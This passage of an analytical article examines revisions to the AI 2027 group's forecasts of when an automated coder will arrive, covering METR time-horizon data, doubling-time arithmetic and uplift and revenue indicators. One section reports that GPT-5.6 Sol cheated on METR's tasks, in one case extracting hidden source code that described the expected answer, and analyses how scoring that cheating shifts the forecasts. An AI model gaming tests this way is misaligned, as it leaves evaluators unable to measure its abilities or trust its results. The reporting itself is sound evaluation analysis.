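| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments limited by computing power | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year revision came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of it came from correcting structural errors in the old model, which implicitly treated software research as never getting harder and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. More measurements of time horizons would not have exposed either error.

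Lifland had partly allowed for such faults. The old model's median was December 2028, but he set his own at 2030 because he suspected the model had mistakes he hadn't identified. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

### The April 2026 update

Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts in the opposite direction, toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update lists four main reasons of different kinds.

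| Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New data |
| Version 1.1 of METR's tests in place of 1.0 | Corrected measurement |
| Doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | New data, corrected measurement and judgement |
| Required 80% horizon cut from three years to one (Kokotajlo only) | Changed judgement, prompted by Opus 4.6 |

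METR's new version of its task set changed the trend without any new AI system. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the old ones were confusing or easy to cheat on. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new set better but thinks its tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the change may come from measuring a different quantity rather than measuring the old one more accurately.

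Kokotajlo's lower requirement is harder to assess. He made the change because Opus 4.6 impressed him, but the system's test results were already in the model as new data. If its time horizon was what impressed him, he counted the same evidence twice, first to move the starting point closer to the target and again to lower the target. If its performance in real work impressed him, that was separate evidence. The update also mentions the rapid commercial growth of coding agents, but it does not explain why that growth, or Opus 4.6, should make one year enough.

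The revision also can't be divided exactly between its causes, because the doubling time and the number of doublings are multiplied together. In the simple formula, Kokotajlo's old values for the doubling time and the requirement give a wait of 49 months, and his new ones give 30. The change in doubling time accounts for about 13 of the roughly 20 months saved if it is made first, but only about 11 if the requirement is changed first.

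Some of the forecast lies outside the model altogether. Lifland's median parameters gave November 2029 in April, but his stated median was mid-2030.

### One system with three time horizons

The update had called the METR trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting automated coding. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not produce a reliable value. The system cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

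The last column of the table applies the simple formula to each result, with a requirement of 2,000 hours and a four-month doubling time.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 30 months |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 19 months |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Under 12 months |

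The choice of scoring rule changes the wait by at least 18 months, more than the 12 months covered by the whole interval of 5 to 40 hours under the standard rule.

Each rule for scoring cheating has a weakness. Counting it as failure can understate a system's ability, because the system might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for finding faults in the test. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a system this capable. More runs of the same tests would not show which rule best predicts performance in a real job.

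METR does not regard any of the three values as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may be reasonable, but an analyst who prefers the 11.3-hour value because it fits the trend cannot also use it as new evidence for the trend.

### Graded predictions and new indicators

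The group also checks its forecasts by comparing the *AI 2027* scenario with what has happened. In April 2026 it estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would mean the automated coder arrives in 2028. In August, the latest update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), put the pace at roughly 70–90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

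The higher figure comes only partly from faster progress. The group also dropped some older predictions from the comparison and changed how it graded others. Progress looks slow compared with the forecast on the measure of how much AI speeds up research, partly because the group now thinks the initial speed-up was smaller than it had assumed. Some predictions were wrong. The scenario had China centralising its AI projects by mid-2026, which Lifland and colleagues believe has not happened, and the survey they used showed public concern about AI growing much less than predicted.

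The August update reduces the forecast's dependence on time horizons by adding two other indicators: coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies, and the leading developer's revenue. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

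5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Lifland and colleagues give this method the most weight because they find it easier to estimate the uplift an automated coder would provide than the time horizon it would need. Current uplift, however, is harder to measure. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of 4, which would shorten the wait to about 13 months. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would lengthen the wait to about 33 months.

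Revenue is easier to count, but a company can earn more by selling to more customers without its AI getting closer to replacing engineers.

All three indicators gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people guessed the main parameters for every method. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but they concede they may have been subconsciously biased. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift parameters.

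In August the forecasters moved their dates only slightly earlier, but they also clarified what they were forecasting. Some had been assuming no deliberate slowdown, while the published notes implied an adjustment for one. All the forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If an automated coder arrives late because governments restrict training, or because companies pause it as OpenAI did in 2026, the delay would not count against the forecast. An analyst using the date in a risk model therefore has to estimate the chance and length of such delays separately.
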